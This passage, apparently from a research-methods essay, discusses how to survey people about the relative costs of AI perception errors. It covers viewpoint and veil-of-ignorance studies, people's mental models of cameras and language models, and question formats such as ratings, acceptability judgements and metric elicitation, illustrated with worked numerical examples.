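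These dilemmas also differ from the choice a camera's designer faces. Bonnefon and colleagues told respondents exactly who would die. The designer has to choose between a small chance of missing someone and many needless stops, and nobody knows in advance whom either will affect. People may feel much less torn between their positions when no one in particular is about to die.

### Letting people see the scene from their position

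Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, fixed the mismatch between role and picture, though they too asked about unavoidable crashes rather than camera errors. In their first study, 184 people wore virtual reality headsets and watched a car head for one of two groups of people. Each participant kept one viewpoint throughout, either in the car, among the pedestrians or elsewhere as an onlooker, and chose which outcome was more acceptable. When asked afterwards whom they had identified with most, the majority named the position they had been given.

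Viewpoint mattered only when the alternative to hitting pedestrians was a cliff. In that case, the odds of accepting danger to the people in the car were about five times as high for respondents answering as observers as for those answering as passengers, and three to four times as high for those answering as pedestrians. Viewpoint had no significant effect on choices between children and adults, or between people on the pavement and people on the road. When the car could hit either pedestrians or a parked van, nearly everyone preferred the van, whatever their viewpoint.

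So people favoured themselves when the choice was plainly between their own life and someone else's, and mostly not otherwise. But each of the eight conditions had only about 23 people, so the study could easily have missed smaller effects. The cliff result is also one significant finding among many tests, and it would be more convincing if it were replicated with different people.

The second study partly provides this. In it, 368 people online watched five-second animations from the car, from the pedestrian's position or from above. When a human driver could either endanger pedestrians or swerve into a train, people with the pedestrian's view tended to favour the swerve even to save one pedestrian. Those watching from above tended to favour it only when four pedestrians were in danger. When the car drove itself, people with different viewpoints mostly agreed. This is reassuring for a survey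 about self-driving cars, though the study concerns who should be put at risk, not how the car should label what it sees.

A bystander is not necessarily a neutral judge. In the cliff scene, observers sided with the pedestrians rather than taking a position between the two parties. They were also among the least confident respondents in the choice between children and adults. Among people who preferred to endanger the adults, observers rated their confidence at about 36 out of 100, compared with 56 to 59 for those standing among the pedestrians. In this case, a detached view seems to have left people less sure of what they thought, though it may remove some bias.

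### Choosing without knowing who you will be

The philosopher John Rawls proposed a stricter way to make people impartial, which is to have them choose the rules of a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place they will have in it. Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, in case they ended up in it. The economist John Harsanyi expected them to choose the rules that give the best total result, since they could end up in any position.

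The idea could be applied to a camera using the invented example from the first section, in which a more sensitive setting detected 8 more pedestrians and caused 120 more false alarms. Suppose each false alarm jolts one passenger. A respondent who could be any of these 128 people has a 1 in 16 chance of being a pedestrian the car would otherwise miss and a 15 in 16 chance of being jolted. Choosing the sensitive setting means accepting a likely jolt to avoid an unlikely but terrible accident. Respondents therefore have to compare the two errors directly, which the sliders don't require.

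Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, tested the veil in seven experiments with more than 6,000 people. Participants first considered a dilemma without knowing which of the people in it they would be, and then answered an ordinary version of it. After this exercise, they more often chose what helped the most people. The effect appeared in a medical dilemma, a real choice between a more and a less effective charity, and a policy question about self-driving cars. Huang and colleagues report that taking other people's perspectives does not by itself explain the effect, so telling respondents to "think about everyone involved" is probably not an adequate substitute for the exercise.

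The same method worked on a question in which people had an obvious personal stake. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, asked who should get a scarce ventilator in the COVID-19 pandemic. Older participants normally opposed giving priority to younger patients, but they favoured it when asked to imagine not knowing their own age. The first study had 414 participants, and the shift towards younger patients appeared again in a second study with 1,276.

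In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) applied the veil to an AI assistant. In five studies with 2,508 participants, each person joined a group of four that harvested trees for money, some in fields with far fewer trees than others. The other three members were really computer programs. The participant chose whether the assistant should help the worst-off or collect as many trees as possible for the group, which meant helping those with the best fields. Some participants chose before learning which field they had, and the others already knew.

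People behind the veil were more likely to tell the assistant to help the worst-off. In the first study, their odds of doing so were 9.3 times those of people who knew their field. A second study with 890 people confirmed the effect but found a ratio of 2.6, which is probably more accurate because the first estimate was very imprecise. The effect also appeared when people played a live version of the game. It was not significant when the researchers replaced the descriptions of the two rules with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", even though charts still showed who would get what. The veil seems to make people think about a rule only when it is described in words.

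The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off and would now gain by switching, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, against 30% of those who had known their field. This stability matters for a product, because a company cannot change a car's settings whenever its customers' circumstances change. However, those who had chosen the largest total harvest were no more likely to keep that choice if they had made it behind the veil (29% against 33%).

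Weidinger and colleagues think that concern for fairness drives the effect more than fear of ending up worst off. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness predicted their choice behind the veil far better than their attitude to risk did. But they explained their choice only after making it and seeing the harvest, and they may have cited fairness because it sounds better than fear of getting the bad field.

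### Does the veil favour one moral theory?

One objection is that the veil favours some moral theories over others, even if it treats people impartially. If a respondent imagines having an equal chance of being a passenger or any one of ten pedestrians, saving the ten looks like the obvious choice. The respondent can easily overlook facts that matter in other moral theories, such as who created the danger and who agreed to bear it. The German ethics commission, for example, wanted to protect people who had no part in creating the risk, such as pedestrians on a pavement. A respondent who thinks only about the odds of being each person has little reason to consider who created the risk.

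An argument by some of the veil's advocates supports this objection. In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue that their findings support consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an action right or wrong. If the veil favours outcomes from the start, their argument is circular, and so is a survey that uses the veil to find out whether the public cares mainly about outcomes.

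The best reply is that the veil has not always led people to the same theory. Participants in the self-driving car experiments moved towards the greatest total benefit, as Harsanyi expected, while those in the harvest game moved towards helping the worst-off, as Rawls expected. These results are compatible, because in a fatal crash someone dies whatever the car does, so the worst position is equally bad under both policies and they differ only in the number of deaths. In the harvest game, the two rules treated the worst-off differently. People's choices behind the veil therefore depend a good deal on the options they are given.

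Philosophers also disagree about what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing in neonatal intensive care, notes that they have derived different medical policies from it. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* traces Rawls's conclusion to his assumption that people will avoid risk, and less cautious people would choose differently.

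Letting people know their position is not neutral either, as the older participants in the ventilator study showed. Many people favour saving the greater number even without a veil, including most of those in Bonnefon and colleagues' first survey, so the veil may strengthen that preference but did not create it.

The reply rebuts the claim that the veil always produces one theory, but it doesn't restore the facts that the veil hides. In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, Bruno et al. (2023) compared a veil modelled on Rawls with one modelled on Harsanyi in dilemmas about self-driving cars, and found that the effect seemed to depend on the order in which people received the information. So it would be unwise to decide how heavily a car should weigh each kind of error from answers given behind a single version of the veil. It would be better to ask some people behind the veil and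 others as ordinary citizens, and to investigate where the two groups disagree.

### A procedure for assigning and checking a position

1. Write down the decision that the answers will serve, and choose the position to match. For a rule that binds everyone, use the citizen's position and the veil in separate groups. To learn what a particular group wants, recruit members of that group.

2. Assign each person one position at random and keep it to the end. Kallioinen and colleagues did this because people who switch positions remember their earlier answers and may try to be consistent with them.

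3. Show the scene from the assigned position, and repeat the role in words on every screen. If the only photographs come from a car, a view from above for all groups is fairer than one that suits only the passengers.

4. Behind a veil, list everyone the respondent might turn out to be and the chance of being each, and describe the options in words. Then test whether people have understood. Weidinger and colleagues paid £0.25 for each correct answer in their comprehension test, and still had to exclude 114 of the 890 people in their second study.

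5. At the end, ask respondents which role they had and whom they identified with. Offer "nobody in particular" as an answer, so that observers need not pick a side.

6. Compare the groups first as assigned, including people who failed the check in step 5, and then without them. If one role is harder to imagine, more people will fail in that group, and dropping them can create a difference that the role did not cause.

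7. After the main answers are in, reveal a position to those who chose behind the veil, along with any facts the veil hid, such as who had agreed to take the risk. Ask whether they would change their answer, and why.

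## Explaining how the machine perceives

Respondents need some idea of how the machine goes wrong, whichever position they answer from. One of Chan and colleagues' respondents wrote, "I struggled to empathize with an AI", and asked what information it gains from dynamic objects. Another wanted a more practical explanation for people who, like them, had no idea at all. People tend to build their mental model of a system, their working picture of how it perceives, decides and fails, from what they know about human sight and knowledge. This can mislead them about both cameras and language assistants.

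### What the network works with

A person looking at a photograph of a street might see a woman waiting to cross. The network that Chan and colleagues tested starts from a grid of colour values and calculates, for every pixel, a probability for each category. Neighbouring pixels influence the result, but the network does not have to identify the woman as a single object, so it can label her coat as human and her legs as road. The researchers therefore needed a rule for counting people. They set the cut-off at half of a person's pixels and note that a different cut-off would also have been possible.

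The network labels one image at a time, so it has no information about whether anything is moving. The survey's "dynamic" category includes parked cars as well as moving ones. Respondents who took the word literally may have rated a different mistake from the one the researchers had in mind.

People also remember what they saw a moment ago. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) showed laypeople sequences of images in which an AI had supposedly marked everyone near a railway track. A few commented that the AI should know that hidden people are still there. Müller points out that a viewer may recognise a blue patch as a person only because they saw that person disappear behind a bush. Software that processes each image separately cannot use what earlier images showed.

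A language model misleads people in another way. It calculates which piece of text is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats. Nearly all the text it learned from is fluent, while a particular fact may appear there only once or twice, so the model learns grammar far more reliably than facts. An invented date of birth reads as smoothly as a real one. We can often tell that a person is unsure because they hesitate or use vague wording. Someone who relies on the same clues with an assistant will miss many of its mistakes, and may then see little reason for it to decline to answer more often.

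### Mistakes that people notice

Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, measured how much people's impression of accuracy can differ from the actual accuracy. Their 225 participants read sentences in which shoppers described either a laptop or a jacket. Each sentence came with a label, and the participants said whether the label was correct. Some sentences were easy to classify, such as one asking for "lots of pockets and a hood". Others were impossible, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one", which referred to a laptop.

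The researchers invented five classifiers and showed each participant the labels from one of them. Three of the classifiers got 8 of 30 sentences wrong, so all three were 73% accurate, but their mistakes fell on different sentences. The other two made no mistakes. Afterwards, participants estimated how many labels had been right:

| Classifier | Measured accuracy | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
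| 8 mistakes, all on easy sentences | 73% | 66% |
| 8 mistakes, all on difficult sentences | 73% | 73% |
| 8 mistakes, all on impossible sentences | 73% | 78% |
| No mistakes, mixed sentences | 100% | 82% |
| No mistakes, easy sentences only | 100% | 95% |

On the mixed sentences, the perfect classifier seemed only four percentage points better than the one that made its mistakes on impossible sentences, but it was actually 27 points better.

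The apparent good judgement in the second row was probably luck. Participants in that group accepted 58% of the labels on difficult sentences, although only 20% were right, and rejected 22% of the labels on impossible sentences, although all were right. These two kinds of error roughly cancelled out.

When participants couldn't tell whether a label was right, they tended to accept it. One explained that many of the phrases fitted both products, so they answered yes unless the label obviously couldn't apply. This helps explain why mistakes on sentences that were impossible to classify hurt a classifier's reputation so little. The researchers didn't tell participants that a machine had produced the labels, so the experiment shows how people judge labels in general. They might be harsher or more lenient if they knew the labels came from an AI.

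Müller's participants knew that they were judging an AI, and the mistakes looked dangerous. In the first experiment, 33 people rated 48 sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. Müller had placed the AI's marks by hand. The average rating was 95 when the AI marked everyone, 66 when it missed people who were hard to see, and 54 when it missed people in plain view. Participants were therefore 12 points more lenient about mistakes they might have made themselves, but they still took off 29 points for those mistakes. The leniency may also have another cause, because people who were hard to see were often farther from the train, where a miss is less dangerous.

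Danger had the largest effect. When the AI missed someone hard to see on the track just ahead of the train, the average rating was 36. When the missed person was far away and off the track, the average was 82. Yet an instruction video had told all the participants that the AI could not judge danger and that its only task was to detect people.

### Expecting the machine to find hard what people find hard

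With language models, people also have to guess how an assistant will do on questions they haven't asked it. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people partly treat the AI as if it were a person, which they call human projection. They describe it with a formula:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

If λ is 0, people correctly judge how hard a task is for the AI. If λ is 1, they assume the task is exactly as hard for the AI as it is for humans.

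The researchers tested the idea with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them and the average adult 67%, but ChatGPT failed about as often on problems that people found easy as on those they found hard. The researchers then asked 222 people to predict how well a randomly chosen person would do, and 911 others to predict the same for ChatGPT. For each extra percentage point of people who got a problem wrong, the predicted chance of success fell by 0.65 percentage points for a person and 0.32 for ChatGPT. The actual drop for ChatGPT was close to zero. If people otherwise reason about the AI as they do about a person, λ is roughly one half.

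Participants also lowered their expectations more after watching ChatGPT fail an easy problem than after watching it fail a hard one, although the easy failures were no more informative. Their reaction would make sense with a pupil, because a child who can't add fractions is unlikely to manage algebra.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people generalising from one answer to another. Each respondent estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then estimated again. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the second estimate was the same as the first. When people did change their estimates, the new ones could be badly wrong. For example, Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, solved a puzzle about who was playing where in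 a football team. Respondents who saw this became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, which it got wrong.

Vafa and colleagues then calculated how well people's expectations would match eight models' performance, depending on how bad a wrong answer was compared with a missed opportunity to use the model. GPT-4 had the best match when the two were equally bad, but the worst when a wrong answer was 99 times as bad, which corresponds to using the model only when at least 99% confident. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. But the scores in the second case ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they came from 500 sampled pairs of questions and a program that predicted people's beliefs. This is decent evidence that the larger models had no advantage when wrong answers were much worse than missed opportunities,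 but weak evidence that they did worse than smaller ones.

If people judge an assistant this way, a survey about when it should decline to answer may set the thresholds wrong. Respondents might demand great caution on questions that sound difficult and let the assistant answer freely on questions that sound easy, even if it makes as many mistakes on both. *On the Perception of Difficulty* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2023) reviewed earlier research and found that it estimated difficulty for humans and for AI separately, without adequately comparing the two.

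These experiments used models that are now old, and the particular mistakes will have changed. In the 2025 version of their paper, Dreyfuss and Raux cite evidence that newer models still performed poorly on some tasks that people find easy. A researcher should still measure the current assistant's errors before explaining them to anyone. Respondents may learn nothing about the version they are using from a well-known failure such as ChatGPT miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry".

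### What would a human see, and what should the machine see?

Müller asked participants how well the AI had done its job of marking every person. Many seem to have judged how safe the train would be instead. That is a problem in an audit of detection software, but it is close to what a researcher wants to learn from a survey about how serious people think different errors are.

Several participants wanted the AI to mark an object as a person if someone could be inside it, such as a pram on the track, even when nobody was visible. Marking an empty pram as a person is a false alarm if the question is what a human would see, but a sensible precaution if the question is what the machine should see.

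The first question is what the picture shows, and it usually has a right answer. Researchers use such answers to train and test a network. The second is which label the system should choose when its probabilities leave room for doubt, and the answer depends on what each mistake would lead to. Chan and colleagues wanted an answer to the second question, but their respondents always knew what the highlighted object was. Calling the object road looks absurd to someone who knows it is a pedestrian. The network has to choose a label without knowing, perhaps with a probability of 60% for road and 40% for human.

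A respondent who finds the mistake absurd may rate it as less serious because it seems unlikely. But the decision rule already multiplies the severity of each error by a probability, so the respondent would be counting the unlikelihood twice. Suppose someone thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. By the formula in the first section, the car should report a pedestrian above a probability of 1/21, or about 5%. If the respondent instead rates a miss as only twice as bad because it hardly ever happens, the threshold rises to one third. The car will then ignore a shape with a 30% chance of being a person, although the respondent would want it to react.

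People may also rate a mistake as less serious because it is forgivable. Overlooking a cyclist in fog seems more excusable than overlooking one in sunshine, but it hurts the cyclist just as much. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest giving each item a "perception weight", based on how much getting it wrong lowers perceived accuracy. They also warn that developers who optimise for perceived accuracy could lead users to trust a system too much. This would be dangerous in a car, because the camera with the best score would make its mistakes where people can't see well either, and where a human driver would be least able to correct them.

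A machine can also outperform human sight. In Müller's experiments, some explanations mentioned that the AI had detected a person before the participant had. Respondents who judge a camera only by what they can see themselves will count some of its correct detections as false alarms, much as Papenmeier and colleagues' participants doubted the perfect classifier.

Even respondents who answer the right question may have a particular scene in mind. In Müller's second experiment, participants gave misses an average rating of 65 and false alarms 79. But when Müller compared only people and objects off the track, participants rated misses lower than false alarms only within 40 metres of the train. A cost matrix has one number for mistaking a human for road, whether the human is a child in front of the bumper or a man on a distant pavement. A survey should therefore show people in a range of positions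 or specify the position.

### Describing the machine

A possible remedy is to tell people how the system works. Müller's video did this in under three minutes, and the position of the missed person still affected the ratings more than anything else. Because all the participants watched the video, it is unclear whether the ratings would have depended on danger even more without it.

Dreyfuss and Raux compared two descriptions directly. In their experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or to an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had solved it. Half of the problems came from a blue set and half from a green set. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both sets, while humans succeeded 78% of the time on blue problems and 23% on green ones, so the best policy was to give the blue problems to humans and the green ones to the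 AI.

For about half of the participants, the AI had a name, typed out its answers and was described as doing things. The others read about a "black box" with no human features. At the end, 34% of the first group and 15% of the second chose the AI for every problem, while 55% and 73% chose the best policy. The difference in choosing the best policy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The researchers changed several features at once, so we don't know which mattered.

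For a camera survey, this suggests writing "the software gives these pixels the label 'road'" rather than "the car thinks this is a road". But the experiment measured how well people predicted an AI's success, and predicting better doesn't guarantee that they will judge more carefully how serious an error is.

No introduction is entirely neutral either. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch one of three short videos about language models or no video. Presenting the models as companions affected what mental capacities people believed the models had. A cautious researcher could write two introductions, give each to half of the respondents, and check whether the two groups weigh the errors differently.

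### Showing real errors

Examples can clarify what a description leaves vague. A photograph next to the network's probabilities for each pixel would immediately show that the network can label only half of a person correctly. But the choice of examples can also push respondents towards trust or distrust.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its failed answers. All the answers were equally useless, but one group saw failures that a person might have made, while the other saw stranger ones. In the researchers' example, someone asks which brand of car seat to buy. Neither a reply about where to install the seat nor one about baby food would help, but the first is easier to understand as a mistake. When offered a link to the chatbot or to parenting articles, 49% of those who had seen the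 understandable failures chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen the strange ones.

A survey that opens with a network's weirdest mistakes will probably have the same effect. Showing a random sample of its errors, along with how often it was right, is safer. The sample should include both misses and false alarms, because someone who has seen only overlooked pedestrians has no reason to think a camera could be too sensitive.

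Examples do not always correct a wrong mental model. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence against this. In the experiment with the blue and green problems, a third of the people with the human-like AI still chose it for everything after 60 rounds of feedback.

### Practice rounds

Papenmeier and colleagues gave everyone four practice sentences, and Müller gave everyone two practice sequences. Neither experiment had a group without practice, so neither shows how much the practice helped. Some of Chan and colleagues' respondents understood the task only after several attempts, which is some reason to expect that practice helps.

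Feedback in a practice round is hard to design because a survey of values, unlike a mathematics test, has no right answers. If the website praises respondents for giving a missed pedestrian a high weight, it teaches them the researcher's opinion. It can instead show how many pedestrians the car would find under the weights they chose and how many false alarms it would cause, next to the figures for a less sensitive setting. Respondents could then adjust the weights and look again.

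Even a practice scene can influence the real answers, because people may stay close to the answers they gave during practice. Giving respondents different practice scenes at random would reveal any influence. The researcher should leave the practice answers out of the averages.

### Simpler tables

To give this kind of feedback, people need to understand a count of errors. Engineers would use a confusion matrix, but Beauxis-Aussalet and Hardman, in *Visualization of Confusion Matrix for Non-Expert Users*, point out that people have to read it both by row and by column, which is tedious and error-prone. In the first section's table, readers find recall by reading across and precision by reading down.

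In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) redesigned the confusion matrix to make its technical terms and layout easier to understand. They tested four alternatives with 483 people, using the example of software that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. According to *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022), people liked a flow chart best, followed by a bar chart.

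*Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) used both charts together in a cancer diagnosis task, because the flow chart shows which direction to read the data and the bar chart shows the quantities. It also reports that adding totals was very helpful for comparing two matrices. People can like a chart and still misread it, so anyone who borrows one of these designs should test whether their own respondents can answer simple questions about it.

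A clear chart can still make one kind of error look more common. The first table in the first section has 10 misses and 30 false alarms, so there are three times as many false alarms as misses. But the misses are 10% of the 100 patches with a pedestrian, while the false alarms are 3.3% of the 900 patches without one, so the miss rate is three times the false alarm rate. A bar chart of the counts encourages readers to compare the counts, while a flow chart that begins with the two groups of patches encourages them to compare the percentages. Respondents should see both together, with a sentence saying what each percentage is a share of.

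### Checking understanding

Before a survey collects any costs, it can ask a few questions that do have right answers. For a driving camera, they might look like this:

| Question | Right answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The software labels a car "dynamic". Has it detected movement? | No, it works from a single image | The respondent takes the category's name literally |
| You make every mistake ten times as costly. What will the car do differently? | Nothing, because only the ratios matter | The respondent is rating each mistake on its own |
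| A mistake is serious but very rare. Should you lower its cost? | No, the software takes the probability into account separately | The respondent may count the probability twice |
| The software reports 120 pedestrians and 90 are real. What are the other 30? | False alarms | The respondent cannot yet read the results |

Vafa and colleagues let people start only after passing two comprehension checks, and Dreyfuss and Raux excluded people who misunderstood the instructions for the mathematics test. Such screening removes some uninformative answers, but it doesn't ensure that people have a sound mental model of the AI. Vafa and colleagues' respondents had all passed the checks, and they still became more confident about questions that the AI then got wrong.

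Excluding people who fail also changes who gets a say. If older people or those with less schooling fail more often, the final costs will reflect their views less, even though they cross the same streets. A fairer approach is to explain the point again, let people retry, and then calculate the costs with and without those who still fail. If a large share of respondents fail, the researcher should rewrite the explanation.

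Attention checks can affect participants' answers. Papenmeier and colleagues added two that looked like ordinary sentences but told participants to answer "no", as if the label were wrong. People who saw the perfect classifier on easy sentences later thought, on average, that it had made 1.5 mistakes, and the researchers suspect the two forced "no" answers contributed. A check should look different from the real task so that participants don't remember it as one of the machine's errors.

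## Choosing the form of the question

Once respondents understand how a camera fails, the researcher has to decide what exactly to ask them. The two settings from the first section's example will do for comparing the options. Call the original setting camera A (10 misses and 30 false alarms) and the more sensitive one camera B (2 misses and 150 false alarms). Camera B is the better choice for anyone who thinks a miss is more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. A researcher can find out whether someone thinks so in at least four ways:

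| Form | Question | What the respondent must do | Signs of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity rating | From 1 to 7, how serious is it to overlook a pedestrian? To report one who isn't there? | Judge each mistake on its own | Nearly every mistake gets the top mark |
| Exchange rate | How many false alarms would you accept to prevent one miss? | Produce a number | Very round numbers, or "as many as it takes" |
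| Acceptability | Camera A finds 90 of 100 pedestrians and raises 30 false alarms. Is that good enough? | Compare the system with a standard of their own | The same answer for every system |
| Choice | Would you rather have camera A or camera B? | Weigh 8 misses against 120 false alarms | Always choosing fewer misses, or choosing a camera that is worse in both respects |

### Ratings and exchange rates

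Ratings take the least effort to give, but they don't require people to compare a miss with a false alarm. Chan and colleagues' sliders had the same problem, even though they ran from 1 to 1,000,000.

Ratings are more useful for finding out which mistakes to ask about in more detail. Best-worst scaling, which serves the same purpose, has people pick the most and least important items from a short list, so they can't mark everything as vital. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* started with thirteen features of a screening test and used this method with 100 people to help shorten the list to four: false positives, false negatives, deaths, and overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). A survey about a camera that could make 30 different mistakes could begin the same way.

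An exchange rate gives the engineers what they need, because they can calculate the threshold from it, but few people have one ready. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, asked ten people about software that diagnoses cancer. All ten knew that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse.

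People who have to give a number may choose a round one such as 100, and it is hard to tell whether they mean one hundred or just "a lot". Asking the question in reverse can help. Someone who would accept 20 false alarms to prevent one miss should also accept 50 misses to avoid 1,000 false alarms. If the second trade horrifies them, they probably had not thought through the rate of 20 to one.

### Judging whether a system is good enough

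In *How Good is 85%?*, Kay, Patel and Kientz (2015) asked people to rate the accuracy of imaginary systems instead of asking for an exchange rate. They described each system in everyday terms, and respondents rated on a seven-point scale whether they would find its accuracy acceptable. In one example, you use your clothes dryer 10 times in three months. An electricity monitor correctly reports 8 of those uses, and twice reports the dryer when you were using something else. Each application came in 16 versions, which combined four levels of recall with four levels of precision, from 50% to 100%.

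From the pattern of ratings, the researchers estimated a weight α between 0 and 1. At 0 people care only about recall, and at 1 they care only about precision. The formula that fitted best was

score = precision^α × recall^(1 − α).

For a burglar alarm that texts the owner about a stranger in the house, α was about 0.36, so people cared more about catching intruders. For the same alarm connected to the police, α was 0.53. The difference makes sense because a needless text is a much smaller nuisance than a needless police visit. A researcher therefore has to say what the system does with its output before asking how accurate it should be, for example whether a falsely detected pedestrian triggers a warning light or the brakes.

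The weight α is not an error cost, so engineers cannot put it into the threshold formula. They have to calculate the score for each setting and pick the setting with the highest score. With the text-message weight of 0.36, camera A scores 0.84 and camera B scores 0.71. Camera B scores higher only if α is below about 0.12.

The first survey had 50 participants, some of whom gave up before the end. In a second survey, 22 people in Seattle rated both the rain forecasts they used and imaginary ones. The model predicted their ratings of the real forecasts to within 0.93 points on average, but always guessing the middle rating would have missed by only 1.09. People were also more forgiving of the real forecasts than of imaginary ones with the same accuracy. So the method seems less suited to predicting whether people will put up with a product than to showing which error they mind more.

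Only the acceptability question can show that people would reject both cameras. A person who has to choose between A and B will choose one, even if they would not want either on the road. But when asked about acceptability, someone who thinks a single overlooked pedestrian is too many will reject every realistic system, and researchers cannot calculate a ratio from sixteen rejections.

### Finding the ratio by halving

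Most people find it easier to choose between two things than to put a number on either. Metric elicitation, which Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues introduced in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018), builds on this. The "metric" is the scoring rule in a person's head, and the method works it out from their choices between pairs of confusion matrices. Cameras A and B would make one such pair:

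| | Camera A | Camera B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found | 90 | 98 |
| Misses | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 30 | 150 |
| Correctly reports nobody | 870 | 750 |

The threshold from the first section's formula, called the *cost share* here, is a false alarm's share of the combined cost of one false alarm and one miss. Compared with camera A, camera B avoids 8 misses and adds 120 false alarms, so the two are equally good for someone whose cost share is 8/(8 + 120), or 1/16. Anyone who picks B must have a cost share below 1/16, and anyone who picks A must have one above it.

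The researcher can therefore begin with a pair that splits the range in half, see which half the respondent's choice falls in, split that half, and continue. Suppose Clara feels a miss is 18 times as bad as a false alarm, although she could not have said so. In each of the invented questions below, the more sensitive camera avoids some misses and adds some false alarms, and the two numbers add up to 128.

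| Question | Misses avoided | False alarms added | Clara picks | Her cost share lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 | More sensitive | 0 and 64/128 |
| 2 | 32 | 96 | More sensitive | 0 and 32/128 |
| 3 | 16 | 112 | More sensitive | 0 and 16/128 |
| 4 | 8 | 120 | More sensitive | 0 and 8/128 |
| 5 | 4 | 124 | Less sensitive | 4/128 and 8/128 |
| 6 | 6 | 122 | Less sensitive | 6/128 and 8/128 |
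| 7 | 7 | 121 | More sensitive | 6/128 and 7/128 |

Question 4 is the choice between cameras A and B. By question 7 the decision is close, because Clara considers 7 misses as bad as 126 false alarms, and the sensitive camera adds 121 false alarms. The remaining range is 1/128 of the original. It corresponds to a threshold of about 5%, which means Clara considers a miss 17 to 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

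The method is less precise for people who think a miss is enormously worse. If Clara had picked the sensitive camera all seven times, we would know only that she considers a miss at least 127 times as bad. For someone with a ratio of 2,250, finding an upper limit would take twelve questions. If the researcher expects ratios like this, splitting the range makes more sense, for example by asking first about 100 to 1 and then about 10 to 1 or 1,000 to 1.

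Real cameras also produce only certain combinations of errors, which may not include those a researcher wants to show. Hiranandani and colleagues' algorithm therefore asks people to compare one classifier at different thresholds. It picks five evenly spaced thresholds from the remaining range and asks about each neighbouring pair. People should like the system more as the threshold rises to their ideal and less beyond it, so their answers show which half of the range to keep. Each halving takes four comparisons, or at most three in a later version, so seven halvings could take over twenty questions.

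### What one wrong answer does

Suppose Clara misreads the first question and picks the less sensitive camera. The software discards every cost share below one half, including hers, and never restores them. She answers the other six questions correctly, choosing the more sensitive camera each time, and the software places her cost share between 64/128 and 65/128. Her camera would then report a pedestrian only above a probability of about 50%, which is almost the same as the equal-cost rule.

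Later mistakes do less harm. If Clara makes a mistake on question 4, her final ratio is between 13 and 15. A mistake on question 5 puts it between 31 and 42, and one on the last question puts it between 15 and 17. People are also more likely to hesitate over the later questions, where the two systems seem nearly equal to them. The main danger is an early mistake by someone who hasn't yet understood the display.

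The researcher cannot detect such an error from the seven answers alone. Each of the 128 possible patterns of answers leads to a different final range, so no pattern is inconsistent. A person who answered by tossing a coin would get a result as precise as Clara's. The researcher needs extra questions to catch this, such as one that offers a camera that is worse in both respects and one that repeats question 1 at the end.

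Another solution is to ask more questions than necessary and find the ratio that best fits all the answers, so that a mistaken answer counts as only one mismatch. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) does something similar with decisions about single cases. The researchers collected language models' yes-or-no decisions about referring patients to emergency care, along with the probability of an emergency the model had given in each case, and looked for the one threshold that best reproduced the decisions. For a car's camera, people could look at a series of shapes, each with its probability of being a person, and say whether the car should brake. This is close to what the car has to do, but people would need to feel the difference between a 3% chance and a 6% chance.

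### Ten people try it

Ali and colleagues were the first to test metric elicitation with real users. Their ten participants chose between two systems for diagnosing cancer, and the software halved the range until it was no more than 0.05 wide, which takes five halvings and leaves 1/32 of the range. The participants then answered fifteen more questions about random pairs, without knowing that these were a test.

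For six of the ten, the recovered rule treated a missed cancer as six or seven times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio was about 2 for two others and about 31 for the remaining two. The figure of 31 is rough, because five halvings left a range of 20 to 63.

For nine of the ten people, the recovered rule agreed with at least 13 of their 15 test choices (87%). For the tenth, it agreed with 11. Ali and colleagues point out that they had nothing to compare these figures with, so they could not say how good the figures were.

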